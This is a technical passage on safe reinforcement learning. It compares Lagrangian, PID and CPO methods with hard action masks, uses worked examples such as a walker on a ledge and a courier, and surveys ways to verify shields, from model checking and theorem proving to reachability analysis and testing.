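Stooke and colleagues explain the oscillation with control theory. The usual update adds up past violations, so the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit. The multiplier peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, which pushes the cost too far below it.

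The effect is easy to derive for the ledge example. Let $p$ and $\lambda$ both follow their gradients in continuous time, with dots for rates of change:

$$\dot p = 1.7 - 0.1\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\,(0.1p - 0.05).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot p = -0.01\,\alpha\,(p - 0.5).$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction. While $p$ stays between 0 and 1, it swings around 0.5 and never settles. The remedy is to add a term to the multiplier that is proportional to the current violation, $\beta\,(0.1p - 0.05)$. The equation becomes

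$$\ddot p = -0.01\,\alpha\,(p - 0.5) - 0.01\,\beta\,\dot p,$$

and the new term acts as friction.

Stooke and colleagues also add a term for how fast the cost is changing, so the penalty can rise before the policy reaches its limit. The three terms form a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the kind that regulates temperature or speed in many machines. In experiments on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the controller damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

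The drawback, as *CSPO* (2026) points out, is that the designer has more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, with the classic and PID updates as special cases.

### Limiting the violation at each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) tries to keep every policy within budget during training. Instead of carrying a price over from one update to the next, it solves a small constrained problem each time:

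$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

Here $A$ and $A_C$ are the advantages for reward and cost, with states drawn from the current policy $\pi_k$ and actions from the new one. The last condition keeps the average KL divergence between the two policies small, which is necessary because the cost estimate uses the states that the current policy visits, and a very different policy would visit other states.

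Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign.

The bound is loose for long tasks. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ is above roughly 0.07. The bound also assumes that the program solves the update exactly. In practice, CPO uses sampled estimates and simplified versions of the objective and constraints. If the policy is over budget and no small step would fix this, CPO makes an update that only reduces cost.

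In the 2017 experiments, CPO nevertheless stayed close to the limit throughout training, while a primal-dual method often overshot or undershot it. In the circle task, the primal-dual robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Its cost then spiked because the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost, had not yet risen enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its return.

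Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 Safety Gym study in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. In the safety-filter experiments described earlier, CPO had the most violations on one of the two tasks.

An agent could still fail during training even if its policy met the budget at every update. A walker whose policy stayed at $p = 0.5$ for 10,000 training walks would fall about 500 times.

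### How well do current methods keep to their budgets?

The final average cost can look fine even when training often went over budget. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared PPO-Lagrangian with their own method, SDLA, on simulated robots with a speed limit and a cost budget of 25, using five random seeds. The last column gives the share of training updates at which the average cost was over budget.

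| Robot | Method | Final reward | Final cost | Updates over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO, no constraint | 5,978 | 958 | not reported |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,206 | 22.5 | 38.7% |
| Ant | SDLA | 3,200 | 19.7 | 6.7% |
| Walker2d | PPO, no constraint | 6,240 | 903 | not reported |
| Walker2d | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,982 | 13.5 | 41.7% |
| Walker2d | SDLA | 3,147 | 14.2 | 13.0% |

The over-budget shares for PPO-Lagrangian come from a rerun that also logged the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian finished within budget on four of the benchmark's five robots.

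Its record is worse on HASARD, a benchmark of six first-person tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian ended within budget in only 3 of the 18 settings, although it exceeded the budget by less than 15 per cent in all but one of the others. The PID version met the budget in 9 settings and exceeded it by at most 5 per cent in the rest. SDLA met it in all 18 and always had the highest reward of the methods within budget. Yu and colleagues ran SDLA themselves but took the other results from archived runs, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

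SDLA computes a new multiplier from each batch of runs. A quadratic term makes the multiplier change smoothly. A second measure of cost, which gives more weight to runs with high penalized returns, lets the multiplier rise before the average cost reaches the budget. If every run had the same cost, the multiplier would start to rise when that cost reached half the budget.

Some of SDLA's advantage could therefore come from aiming below the budget. To test this, Yu and colleagues built a variant with a fixed target of half the budget, tuned to respond as SDLA does when all runs have the same cost. On Ant, the variant exceeded the budget in 24.8 per cent of updates, compared with 6.7 per cent for SDLA, so the adaptive part matters. On Swimmer, another robot in the benchmark, the variant exceeded the budget in 74.1 per cent of updates and SDLA in 27.1 per cent.

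## When is a constrained MDP the same as a hard mask?

A constrained MDP is equivalent to a hard mask if the budget is zero and costs are never negative. With a larger budget they differ, although a limit on the cost of every run can still be expressed as a mask if the state includes the remaining budget.

### The zero-budget case

Take a problem with finitely many states and actions. As in the linear programme, the expected cost is a sum over how often the agent makes each choice:

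$$J_C(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the average cost of taking $a$ in $s$. No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. A policy therefore meets a budget of zero exactly when every action it takes, in every state it can reach, is free.

Suppose we treat any nonzero cost as a failure and run the deletion algorithm for closed safe sets. The algorithm keeps a state only if some action there has zero cost and is certain to lead to a state it also keeps. The mask allows only such actions. Assume also that every trajectory starts in the set $\Omega$ of kept states.

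- If a policy obeys the mask, it stays in $\Omega$ and takes only free actions, so $J_C(\pi) = 0$.
- If a policy breaks the mask in a state it can reach, it either takes a costly action or risks entering a deleted state. In a state deleted in the first pass, every action has a cost. In a state deleted later, every action has a cost or might lead to a state deleted earlier. There are finitely many passes, so every policy has some chance of incurring a cost from there, and $J_C(\pi) > 0$.

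The policies that meet the budget are therefore exactly those that obey the mask in every state they reach.

In the ledge example with $d = 0$, crossing has an average cost of 0.1, so the algorithm deletes Ledge and the mask at Start is (1, 0, 0). The walker takes the road and gets a return of 1, which matches the formula $1 + 17d$ from the previous section.

The proof fails if costs can be negative. Suppose each safe crossing had a cost of $-1/9$. The expected cost of the ledge path would be $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 1/9 = 0$, so a walker could take it every time, stay within a budget of zero, and still fall on one walk in ten.

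Because the zero-budget problem is an ordinary MDP inside $\Omega$, it has a deterministic optimal policy, and the best action in a state doesn't depend on where other runs begin. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the same observation for deterministic systems and calls the largest closed safe set the viability kernel. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes its never-fail problem as a limiting case of the constrained MDP in which either the budget is zero or the costs are infinite.

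Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer hard constraints from demonstrations. They represent a constraint as a set of deleted state-action pairs, then also delete any action that leads to a state with no actions left, and repeat. They note that a state with no actions could have several interpretations when transitions are random. Only one fits the equivalent constrained MDP, whose budget is zero, which is to delete every action that has any chance of leading to such a state.

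### Why no mask gives the optimum at a budget of 0.05

At $d = 0.05$ the best walker takes the ledge path half the time, for an average return of 1.85. A mask at Start can allow only the road, only the ledge path, or both. If it allows only the road, the return is 1. If it allows the ledge path, a walker who maximizes reward takes that path every time, for a return of 2.7 and twice the permitted cost. No mask therefore produces the constrained optimum.

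A mask determines which actions may have a positive probability, but not how large that probability may be. A policy that takes the ledge path on 50 per cent of walks meets the budget and one that takes it on 90 per cent does not, but any mask that allows one of these policies also allows the other. The safety levels described earlier avoid this problem by having the agent choose how to divide its risk, which makes the probabilities part of the action.

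### A limit on every run

Designers often want to limit the total cost of each run instead of the average across runs. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a car, which can't keep driving once its tank is empty, even if its average fuel use is within the limit.

Suppose a courier makes three deliveries per round. For each one, the road earns 1, while a rough track earns 2 but damages the parcel half the time. The courier may damage at most one parcel per round. The mask depends on how much damage the limit still permits:

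| Delivery | Damage still permitted | Allowed routes | Best expected reward from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | road, track | 4.75 |
| Second | 1 | road, track | 3.5 |
| Second | 0 | road | 2 |
| Third | 1 | road, track | 2 |
| Third | 0 | road | 1 |

The first entry is $2 + (3.5 + 2)/2 = 4.75$ because the courier takes the track, which damages the parcel half the time. A mask based only on the delivery number could allow the track only once, so the courier would earn 4. If the limit of one damaged parcel applied only on average, the courier could take the track twice and earn 5, but would damage two parcels in a quarter of the rounds.

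Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z$ to the state in this way. It starts at $d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where the division by $\gamma$ accounts for discounting. The limit holds if $z$ never drops below zero.

Blocking each action that could cost more than remains is sometimes not enough. Suppose the road is closed for the third delivery. The courier must then keep one unit of damage in reserve, so the mask has to block the track for the first two deliveries. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, compute the smallest budget that makes each action safe:

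$$k(s,a) = \max_{s'} \Big[ D(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k(s',a') \Big].$$

The maximum covers every possible next state, and $D$ is 1 if the step could cause damage and 0 otherwise. The program starts with $k = 0$ everywhere and repeats the calculation until nothing changes. With the road closed at the end, taking the track at the first delivery requires a budget of 2, and taking the road requires 1. Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy based on the state and remaining budget is safe exactly when it gives zero probability to every action whose $k(s,a)$ exceeds that budget, so the constraint is equivalent to a hard mask on the state and remaining budget together.

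The extended problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained MDP with a limit on average cost may not. But the extended problem can be much larger than the original, because the program may have to distinguish many values of the remaining budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, since the knapsack problem is a special case. The problem becomes manageable if costs have few digits, or if the designer accepts going slightly over budget and the largest possible cost is not too big.

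They also show that the best return can jump as the budget changes. In the ledge example, any limit below one fall per walk rules out the ledge path completely, while a limit of one allows it every time, so the best return jumps from 1 to 2.7 when the limit reaches one.

### Where other constraints fit

Researchers use several other constraints, and those with similar names can differ in important ways. In the table, $w$ is a limit on the cost of a single step and $\delta$ is a limit on probability.

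| Constraint | Requirement | Equivalent mask |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | average over runs is at most $d$ | only if $d = 0$ |
| Total cost in every run | never more than $d$ | on the state and remaining budget |
| Instantaneous hard constraint | every step costs at most $w$ | on the original state |
| Expected cost per step | average cost at each step is at most $w$ | only if $w = 0$ |
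| Chance constraint | probability of ever failing is at most $\delta$ | only if $\delta = 0$ |

A designer can turn an instantaneous hard constraint into a zero-budget problem by replacing the cost with 1 when a step's cost exceeds $w$ and 0 otherwise. The deletion algorithm then produces the mask. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) covers unsafe states as well as unsafe actions, so its agent has to consider which states an action can lead to. The agent satisfies the constraint at every step while it learns, and its regret nearly matches that of unconstrained learning.

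"State-wise" is a common name for constraints that apply at every step, as in the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023). But some state-wise methods enforce a weaker condition. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), for example, aims to satisfy the constraints in expectation. A car that drives at 40 km/h on half its trips and 60 km/h on the others meets a 50 km/h limit in expectation, but breaks it on half its trips.

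Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limit on total cost can always be rewritten as a limit on the cost at each step. Each step's limit is the remaining budget, which depends on the cost the agent has already incurred. Fixed limits would not work, because if the agent may incur a cost of 1 at either of two steps but not both, each step's limit must be at least 1, which would allow a total of 2. For costs in individual runs, the conversion therefore requires the state to include the remaining budget.

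A chance constraint limits the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. That probability can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps per run, so Wachi and colleagues note that limiting the expected number to $\delta$ is a cautious substitute for limiting the probability to $\delta$. The substitute can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose a robot slides onto wet ground in 2 per cent of runs and spends ten steps there each time. It meets a chance limit of 0.02, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2. To reduce that to 0.02, it could slide in only one run in 500.

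*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that limiting a suitable cumulative cost can guarantee a chance constraint without being equivalent to it. The two are equivalent when the first failure ends the run and has an undiscounted cost of 1, so a budget of 0.05 in the ledge example is the same as a 5 per cent limit on the chance of failure.

### When a penalty is as good as a mask

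As the previous section showed, any penalty above 17 per fall keeps the walker off the ledge path. Avoiding the path is too cautious for a budget of 0.05, but it is the right policy for a budget of zero, and the mask gives the same policy.

A finite penalty is enough in every finite problem that has a safe policy. Let $J_{\text{safe}}$ be the best return without any risk of cost. An unsafe policy $\pi$ stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds its extra return per unit of cost, so the threshold is

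$$\lambda^* = \max_{\pi:\, J_C(\pi) > 0} \frac{J(\pi) - J_{\text{safe}}}{J_C(\pi)}.$$

We only need to check the deterministic policies, and there are finitely many of them, so the maximum is finite. For the ledge path it is $(2.7 - 1)/0.1 = 17$.

Massiani and colleagues prove a version for deterministic systems that also covers continuous states. They assume that a system outside the viability kernel fails within at most $T$ steps. In discrete time, any penalty above the following value makes every optimal policy safe, and optimal among safe policies:

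$$p^* = \left[ R_U\, \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right] \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}.$$

Here $R_U$ is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state inside it under the best safe policy. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that doesn't lead into the kernel, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the system inside. The bracket compares the most an agent can collect once failure is unavoidable with the least it is guaranteed if it stays safe. The last factor offsets the discounting of the penalty, which comes late. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is about 3 if failure takes at most 10 steps, 194 for 50 steps, and more than 37,000 for 100.

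The designer usually can't compute this threshold in advance. It depends on the viability kernel, the values inside it and the longest time to failure. A designer who knew the kernel and the dynamics could build the mask directly. The threshold also depends on the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to hold its orbit. With a reward of 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right position at any speed, they needed a penalty of 111.

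Setting the penalty extremely high makes learning harder in practice, although every value above the threshold works in theory. If only one crossing in a million ended in a fall, the threshold in the ledge example would be about 2 million. A walker might make 100,000 crossings without a fall and conclude that the ledge path was worth 3. The penalty from a single fall would then outweigh every other reward in the next update. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems. Their proof also no longer applies once a neural network approximates the values, because states inside and outside the kernel then share parameters.

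Sauté RL had this difficulty in its experiments. In theory, every step after the budget runs out gets an infinite penalty, which is equivalent to enforcing the budget on every run. The implementation uses a finite penalty $n$ instead of a mask. On a double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more outliers, although the differences were not large.

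With moderate penalties, Sootla and colleagues' method kept all the plotted test runs on a single pendulum within budget when added to PPO, SAC or TRPO, another policy-gradient method. Some runs with CPO and the Lagrangian methods went over budget. Sootla and colleagues describe their result as safety with probability 1, but 100 test runs per policy can't rule out rare violations. In a harder robot task, a few of its runs went over budget. Unlike an exact mask, the method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

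### Why multipliers struggle with a budget of zero

Primal-dual methods learn the penalty instead of fixing it in advance. Their convergence proofs often assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet the constraint with room to spare. If $\bar\pi$ is such a policy, the best multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J^* - J(\bar\pi)}{d - J_C(\bar\pi)},$$

where $J^*$ is the constrained optimum. At $d = 0.05$, the road has a cost of 0, so the bound is $(1.85 - 1)/0.05 = 17$. At $d = 0$, no policy can have a cost below the budget, and the denominator is never positive. A finite multiplier still exists in a finite problem, as the penalty argument shows, but this bound no longer tells the designer how large it might be.

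With a budget of zero, the multiplier also can never fall. It normally falls when the policy is under budget, but no policy can be under a budget of zero. If the policy violates the constraint often early in training, the multiplier can rise far above the level the final policy needs and stay there. A softmax policy always keeps a little probability on the ledge path, so its expected cost never reaches zero and the multiplier keeps growing.

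A small positive budget again lets some policies satisfy the constraint with room to spare, but the optimal policy uses the whole budget. With $d = 0.001$, it takes the ledge path on 1 per cent of walks and falls on 0.1 per cent of all walks.

### Action mapping

In a zero-budget problem, a mask removes the constraint from learning, but masking can be harder with continuous actions because the allowed set may have an irregular shape or consist of separate pieces. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger et al., 2024) trains a network to produce the allowed actions. The method needs a feasibility model, a function that indicates whether an action satisfies the state-wise constraints now and leaves some way to satisfy them later.

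Training has two stages. First, a feasibility policy $\pi_f(s,z)$ learns to map each point $z$ in a fixed range to an allowed action, so that evenly spread values of $z$ give evenly spread allowed actions. Then a second policy learns which $z$ to choose to earn the most reward. If the feasibility policy can produce every allowed action and no others, the second stage is an ordinary MDP with $z$ as the action. Nearby values of $z$ can produce actions on opposite sides of an obstacle, which helps the agent explore both sides.

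Theile and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm with seven joints and up to 20 obstacles. The feasibility model covered only one step ahead, which was enough because the simulated arm had no inertia and could always stop. Action mapping and projection learned much faster than plain PPO and PPO-Lagrangian and ended with higher returns. Action mapping had fewer violations and slightly higher returns than projection. Adding a rule that replaced any remaining disallowed action with no movement gave the best return and no violations.

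The second task resembled flying an aircraft that can't stop or turn sharply. The agent had to collect 10 targets among 30 obstacles, with only an approximate feasibility model. Action mapping again did better than projection, while the Lagrangian agent concentrated on avoiding violations and failed to learn the task. The Lagrangian agents did not have the feasibility model, so the comparison with them mostly shows the value of having one. Each method also had only three training runs. The learned feasibility policy still produced some disallowed actions, so Theile and colleagues don't claim a strict guarantee.

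### Choosing between a mask and a budget, or using both

The case for hard constraints rests on what happens in individual runs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* argues that engineers need to specify the conditions under which a system will never fail in a given way. Average limits can be misleading even in a deterministic environment. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that CPO and a Lagrangian method produced policies that met the average limit by behaving safely from some starting positions and unsafely from others.

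Budgets work better than hard masks when some risk is unavoidable, because a zero-budget problem then has no solution. Massiani and colleagues recommend a limit on risk in such cases. According to Wachi and colleagues, constraints that must hold with certainty usually lower the reward, so the choice should depend on how much safety the task requires. A budget also suits costs that are tolerable in small amounts, such as wear or delay. Primal-dual methods can learn to stay within a budget without a model of the environment.

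Many tasks have both kinds of cost. The designer can then mask the actions that might lead to a catastrophe and set a budget for the rest:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(a \mid s) = 0 \ \text{ wherever } m(s,a) = 0.$$

In the linear programme, masking means deleting the variables for masked actions. PPO-Lagrangian masks the logits and updates the multiplier as usual. Removing the zero-budget constraint from the objective also removes its multiplier, and the remaining budget often leaves slack.

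Suppose the walker at Start has a third route, a field path that leads Home with a return of 1.5 but muddies his boots. Muddy boots have a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.2 per walk. With the ledge path masked, the best policy takes the field path on 20 per cent of walks, for an expected return of 1.1, and the walker never falls.

Suppose the designer instead uses a single budget and counts a fall as 10 pairs of muddy boots. The ledge path then has an average cost of $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, the same as the field path, but it adds 1.7 to the return instead of 0.5. The best walker uses the whole budget on the ledge path and falls on 2 per cent of walks. To prevent this, the designer would have to count a fall as more than 34 pairs of muddy boots, a threshold that, unlike the mask, depends on the rewards.

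The designer needs to check that the two constraints are compatible. If the road were closed, the mask would leave only the field path, and every walk would exceed the budget of 0.2.

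## How is a mask verified, and what does an error in it cost?

A mask can rule out a catastrophe only if three claims hold, each of which needs its own evidence: the rule behind the mask captures what the designer means by safe, the model covers everything the real system can do, and the code computes the rule correctly.

In the ledge example, the rule "never enter Fall" would allow a walker to get Home with a broken ankle. If the model left out the one-in-ten chance of falling during a crossing, the deletion algorithm would keep Ledge in the closed safe set, and the proof that the walker never falls would hold only in the model. A program that lists the actions in a different order from the policy network would apply the right mask to the wrong actions. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that checking a step against a specification doesn't make the specification legitimate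 or show that its assumptions about the environment are true.

Formal verification mostly shows that a mask follows from a given rule and model. Evidence that the model fits the real system has to come from observation, and people have to judge whether the rule is the right one.

### Checking every state

In a small problem, a program can check the mask one state at a time. It confirms that the safe set contains no failure states, that every state in the set has an allowed action, and that every possible result of an allowed action is also in the set. The induction proof for closed safe sets relies on these three facts. Checking them takes only one pass over the transitions, so the checker can be much simpler than the program that computed the mask. But the number of states multiplies with each new variable, and ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

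Probabilistic model checking also works through the states, but it computes the probability of failure instead of only whether failure is possible. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) turns these probabilities into a mask with the TempestPy library. For each action, TempestPy computes the lowest risk of failure the agent can achieve afterwards, and allows the action if that risk is within a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one. TempestPy stores every state explicitly, so it works only for small models, although the user can shrink a model by leaving out details that don't affect safety.

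Like Jansen and colleagues' shield, TempestPy checks each choice separately, so a threshold of 0.2 would allow both shortcuts in the three-stage example. The paper's statement that the shield provably enforces the threshold therefore doesn't mean that the shield limits total risk.

The computed probabilities can also be wrong. Value iteration, the most widely used algorithm, starts from an estimate of zero, improves it repeatedly and stops when two successive estimates are close. Suppose a walker on a ledge has a 0.00005 chance per step of falling, the same chance of reaching the end, and otherwise stays on the ledge. The true probability of eventually falling is 0.5, but the first improved estimate is 0.00005, so a program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.0001 would report 0.00005.

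Interval iteration avoids this error by also computing an upper estimate, which starts at 1, and stopping only when the two estimates are close. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) proves the algorithm correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and extends the proof to low-level code, including its rounding. The verified code is about as fast as existing tools.

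Such proofs catch errors that testing can easily miss. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for another reliable algorithm had an omission that showed up in only 1 of 78 benchmark models. Their proof covers the central calculation of a model checker, but a shield would also need correct code to build the model and look up the mask.

### Proving a rule for infinitely many states

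A theorem prover can treat position and speed as symbols, so one proof covers all their values. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a point $e$. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$, and at most $T$ seconds pass between decisions. It may always brake, at rate $B$, but it may accelerate at rate $A$ only if

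$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for the full interval, and the last term is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with $A = B = 1$ and $T = 1$, the train needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes now and 241 metres if it accelerates first. The mask therefore allows only braking when the end point is between 200 and 241 metres ahead.

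The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that stays true from one decision to the next. Here it is $x + v^2/2B \le e$, which means the train can still stop in time. The designer has to prove that the invariant implies safety, that every allowed action preserves it, and that at least one action is always allowed.

The work of proving a mask correct grows with the complexity of the rule and the physics, not with the number of states. A person usually has to find the invariant. The prover can prove the rest automatically if the equations of motion have polynomial solutions, but it may need help otherwise. For ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, researchers proved a general symbolic result in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and separately compared the system's policy with that result, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019).

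*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses KeYmaera X to derive two runtime checks from a verified model. The controller monitor checks whether the verified rule permits an action, so it serves as the mask. The model monitor checks whether the last observed step fits the model's physics. For the train, it would detect brakes weaker than $B$. If the model is accurate, the agent stays safe throughout training with any learning algorithm.

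When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the method allows every action, because the proof no longer applies. This default is questionable, since a rule based on a slightly wrong model may still be much safer than no rule.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. The table shows how policies trained for 100,000 steps performed from 12,848 starting states.

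| Training | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but the car fell too far behind the one in front from 96 per cent of starting states. These figures contradict the paper's text, according to which the monitored car fell behind less often. The proved rule covered only collisions, so a car that always drops back satisfies it. In a second test, the simulator sometimes shifted the car's relative position in a way the model did not include, and policies trained with the monitors then crashed from between three and seven starting states.

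*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) reduces this dependence on a single model by starting with several. The agent may take only actions that are safe under all of them, and the program drops a model when an observation contradicts it. The guarantee holds only if one of the models is accurate and some action is always safe under all the remaining models. With an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the new method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method crashed 204 times. However, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proof did not cover the code that ran. They note that a verified compiler could close this gap.

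### Enclosing everything that could happen next

Set-based reachability computes a region that contains every state the system could reach after an action, given bounded disturbances. The action is safe if the whole region lies inside a closed safe set. Krasowski and colleagues describe the safe set by inequalities $Cs \le q$ and the reachable region as a zonotope with centre $c$ and segments $G$. The region lies inside the safe set exactly when

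$$Cc + |CG|\mathbf{1} \le q,$$

where the bars make every entry positive and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that adds up each row. The left side is the furthest the region extends towards each limit.

In one dimension, suppose an action leads to a position centred on 0.5 with a radius of 0.2, and the limit is 1. The furthest position is $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$, so the mask allows the action. An action that leads to a position centred on 0.9 with the same radius could reach 1.1, so the mask blocks it.

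For most representations of the safe set, computation time grows polynomially with the number of state variables. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an older method, can handle safe sets of any shape, but its computation time grows exponentially and becomes impractical beyond about four variables. Set-based methods only handle certain shapes, and even for those, converting the safe set into inequalities takes too much computation when there are many variables. Markgraf and colleagues instead keep the safe set as a zonotope and check whether one zonotope lies inside the other.

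A failed test doesn't prove that an action is unsafe, because the computed region usually includes states the system can't reach. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that no algorithm can decide exact reachability for every system that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and use one action in each. It follows the reachable regions forward until the safety check fails, then looks for another action there or, if it is too late to prevent the failure, at earlier steps. If the search fails, it returns "unknown". The method repaired controllers on three benchmarks.

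Checking only the region the system is about to enter also saves computation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does this for safety certificates, learned functions meant to prove that a system stays safe. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, its monitor detected violations with little extra computation.

### Verifying the policy before shielding it

A shield can be unnecessary in states where the policy already acts safely. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) splits the possible inputs into regions and uses samples to estimate where the policy is safe. A formal verifier then checks the regions that seem safe. The shield runs only in regions not verified as safe.

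The selective shield was tested on a navigation task in which a point must reach a target without hitting obstacles. Verification took about two hours per policy. A shield that checked every action made an episode take 31 to 40 times as long as running the policy alone. The selective shield ran at 29 to 45 per cent of steps, which reduced this to 13 to 22 times as long. A second test, on a simulated robot, omitted formal verification to save time, so there was only statistical evidence that the unshielded regions were safe.

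This kind of verification applies to one trained network. If the developer retrains the network, its safe regions may change and the verifier has to run again. A mask that covers every state doesn't depend on the policy, so it can stay in place after retraining.

### Comparing the model with recorded behaviour

Conformance checking tests whether a model covers the real system's observed behaviour. For each recorded step, the program computes the region the model predicts from the starting state and action, then checks whether the recorded next state is inside it. If the model predicts 0.3 to 0.7 and the recorded state is 0.74, the region's radius must grow from 0.2 to at least 0.24. The predicted region for an action centred on 0.78 then reaches 1.02 instead of 0.98, so the mask has to block that action. Krasowski and colleagues suggest using such checks to justify simple models with an added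 disturbance term.

A model that matches the recordings may still be wrong about rare events. If a model of the ledge left out falls, there would be a 12 per cent chance that 20 recorded crossings included no fall to reveal the error. Recordings made with the mask in place can show that an allowed action is dangerous, but they can't show that a blocked action was safe, because they contain no blocked actions.

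### Testing the code

Property-based testing generates many random states and checks properties that should hold in all of them. Every safe state should have an allowed action, and every simulated result of an allowed action should be another safe state. If the train's end point moves closer, acceleration that was masked should stay masked. The developer doesn't need to know the correct mask for each state to run these tests. When a test fails, the testing tool can search for a simpler state that produces the same error.

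If a simulator already enforces the rules, a developer can check the mask against it directly. In the taxi problem, a program can try all 3,000 state-action pairs and check whether the mask correctly records which ones change the state. In a large game, a program can check only a sample of positions, which should include rare ones such as the last move before a deadline.

Agreement between a mask and a simulator is weaker evidence that the mask is correct if the two share code or come from the same misreading of the rules. Pranger and Könighofer generate their safety model automatically from the definition of a simulated grid world. This prevents mismatches between the two but doesn't show whether either matches a real building. For other environments, the user must write a function that translates observations into model states, and an error in that function would produce the mask for the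 wrong state.

### What does a clean test record establish?

Suppose a system completes $n$ independent runs without a violation. If the true probability of a violation per run is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.03 per cent, so a system used a million times could still fail about 300 times. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs.

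Corsi and colleagues show that a short test can miss unsafe behaviour. They trained more than 250 agents on the navigation task and selected the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found inputs on which each agent could act unsafely. In later tests without a shield, their collision rates ranged from 0.21 to 0.62 per cent. If these are rates per trial, even the worst of the five had a 54 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

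The bound applies only to the tested conditions. Ten thousand runs on dry ground do not test the mask on ice. Replaying the same few scenarios ten thousand times also does not give ten thousand independent tests. The policy is one of the conditions too, because a cautious policy may never reach the state where the mask is wrong, while a later version may reach it often.

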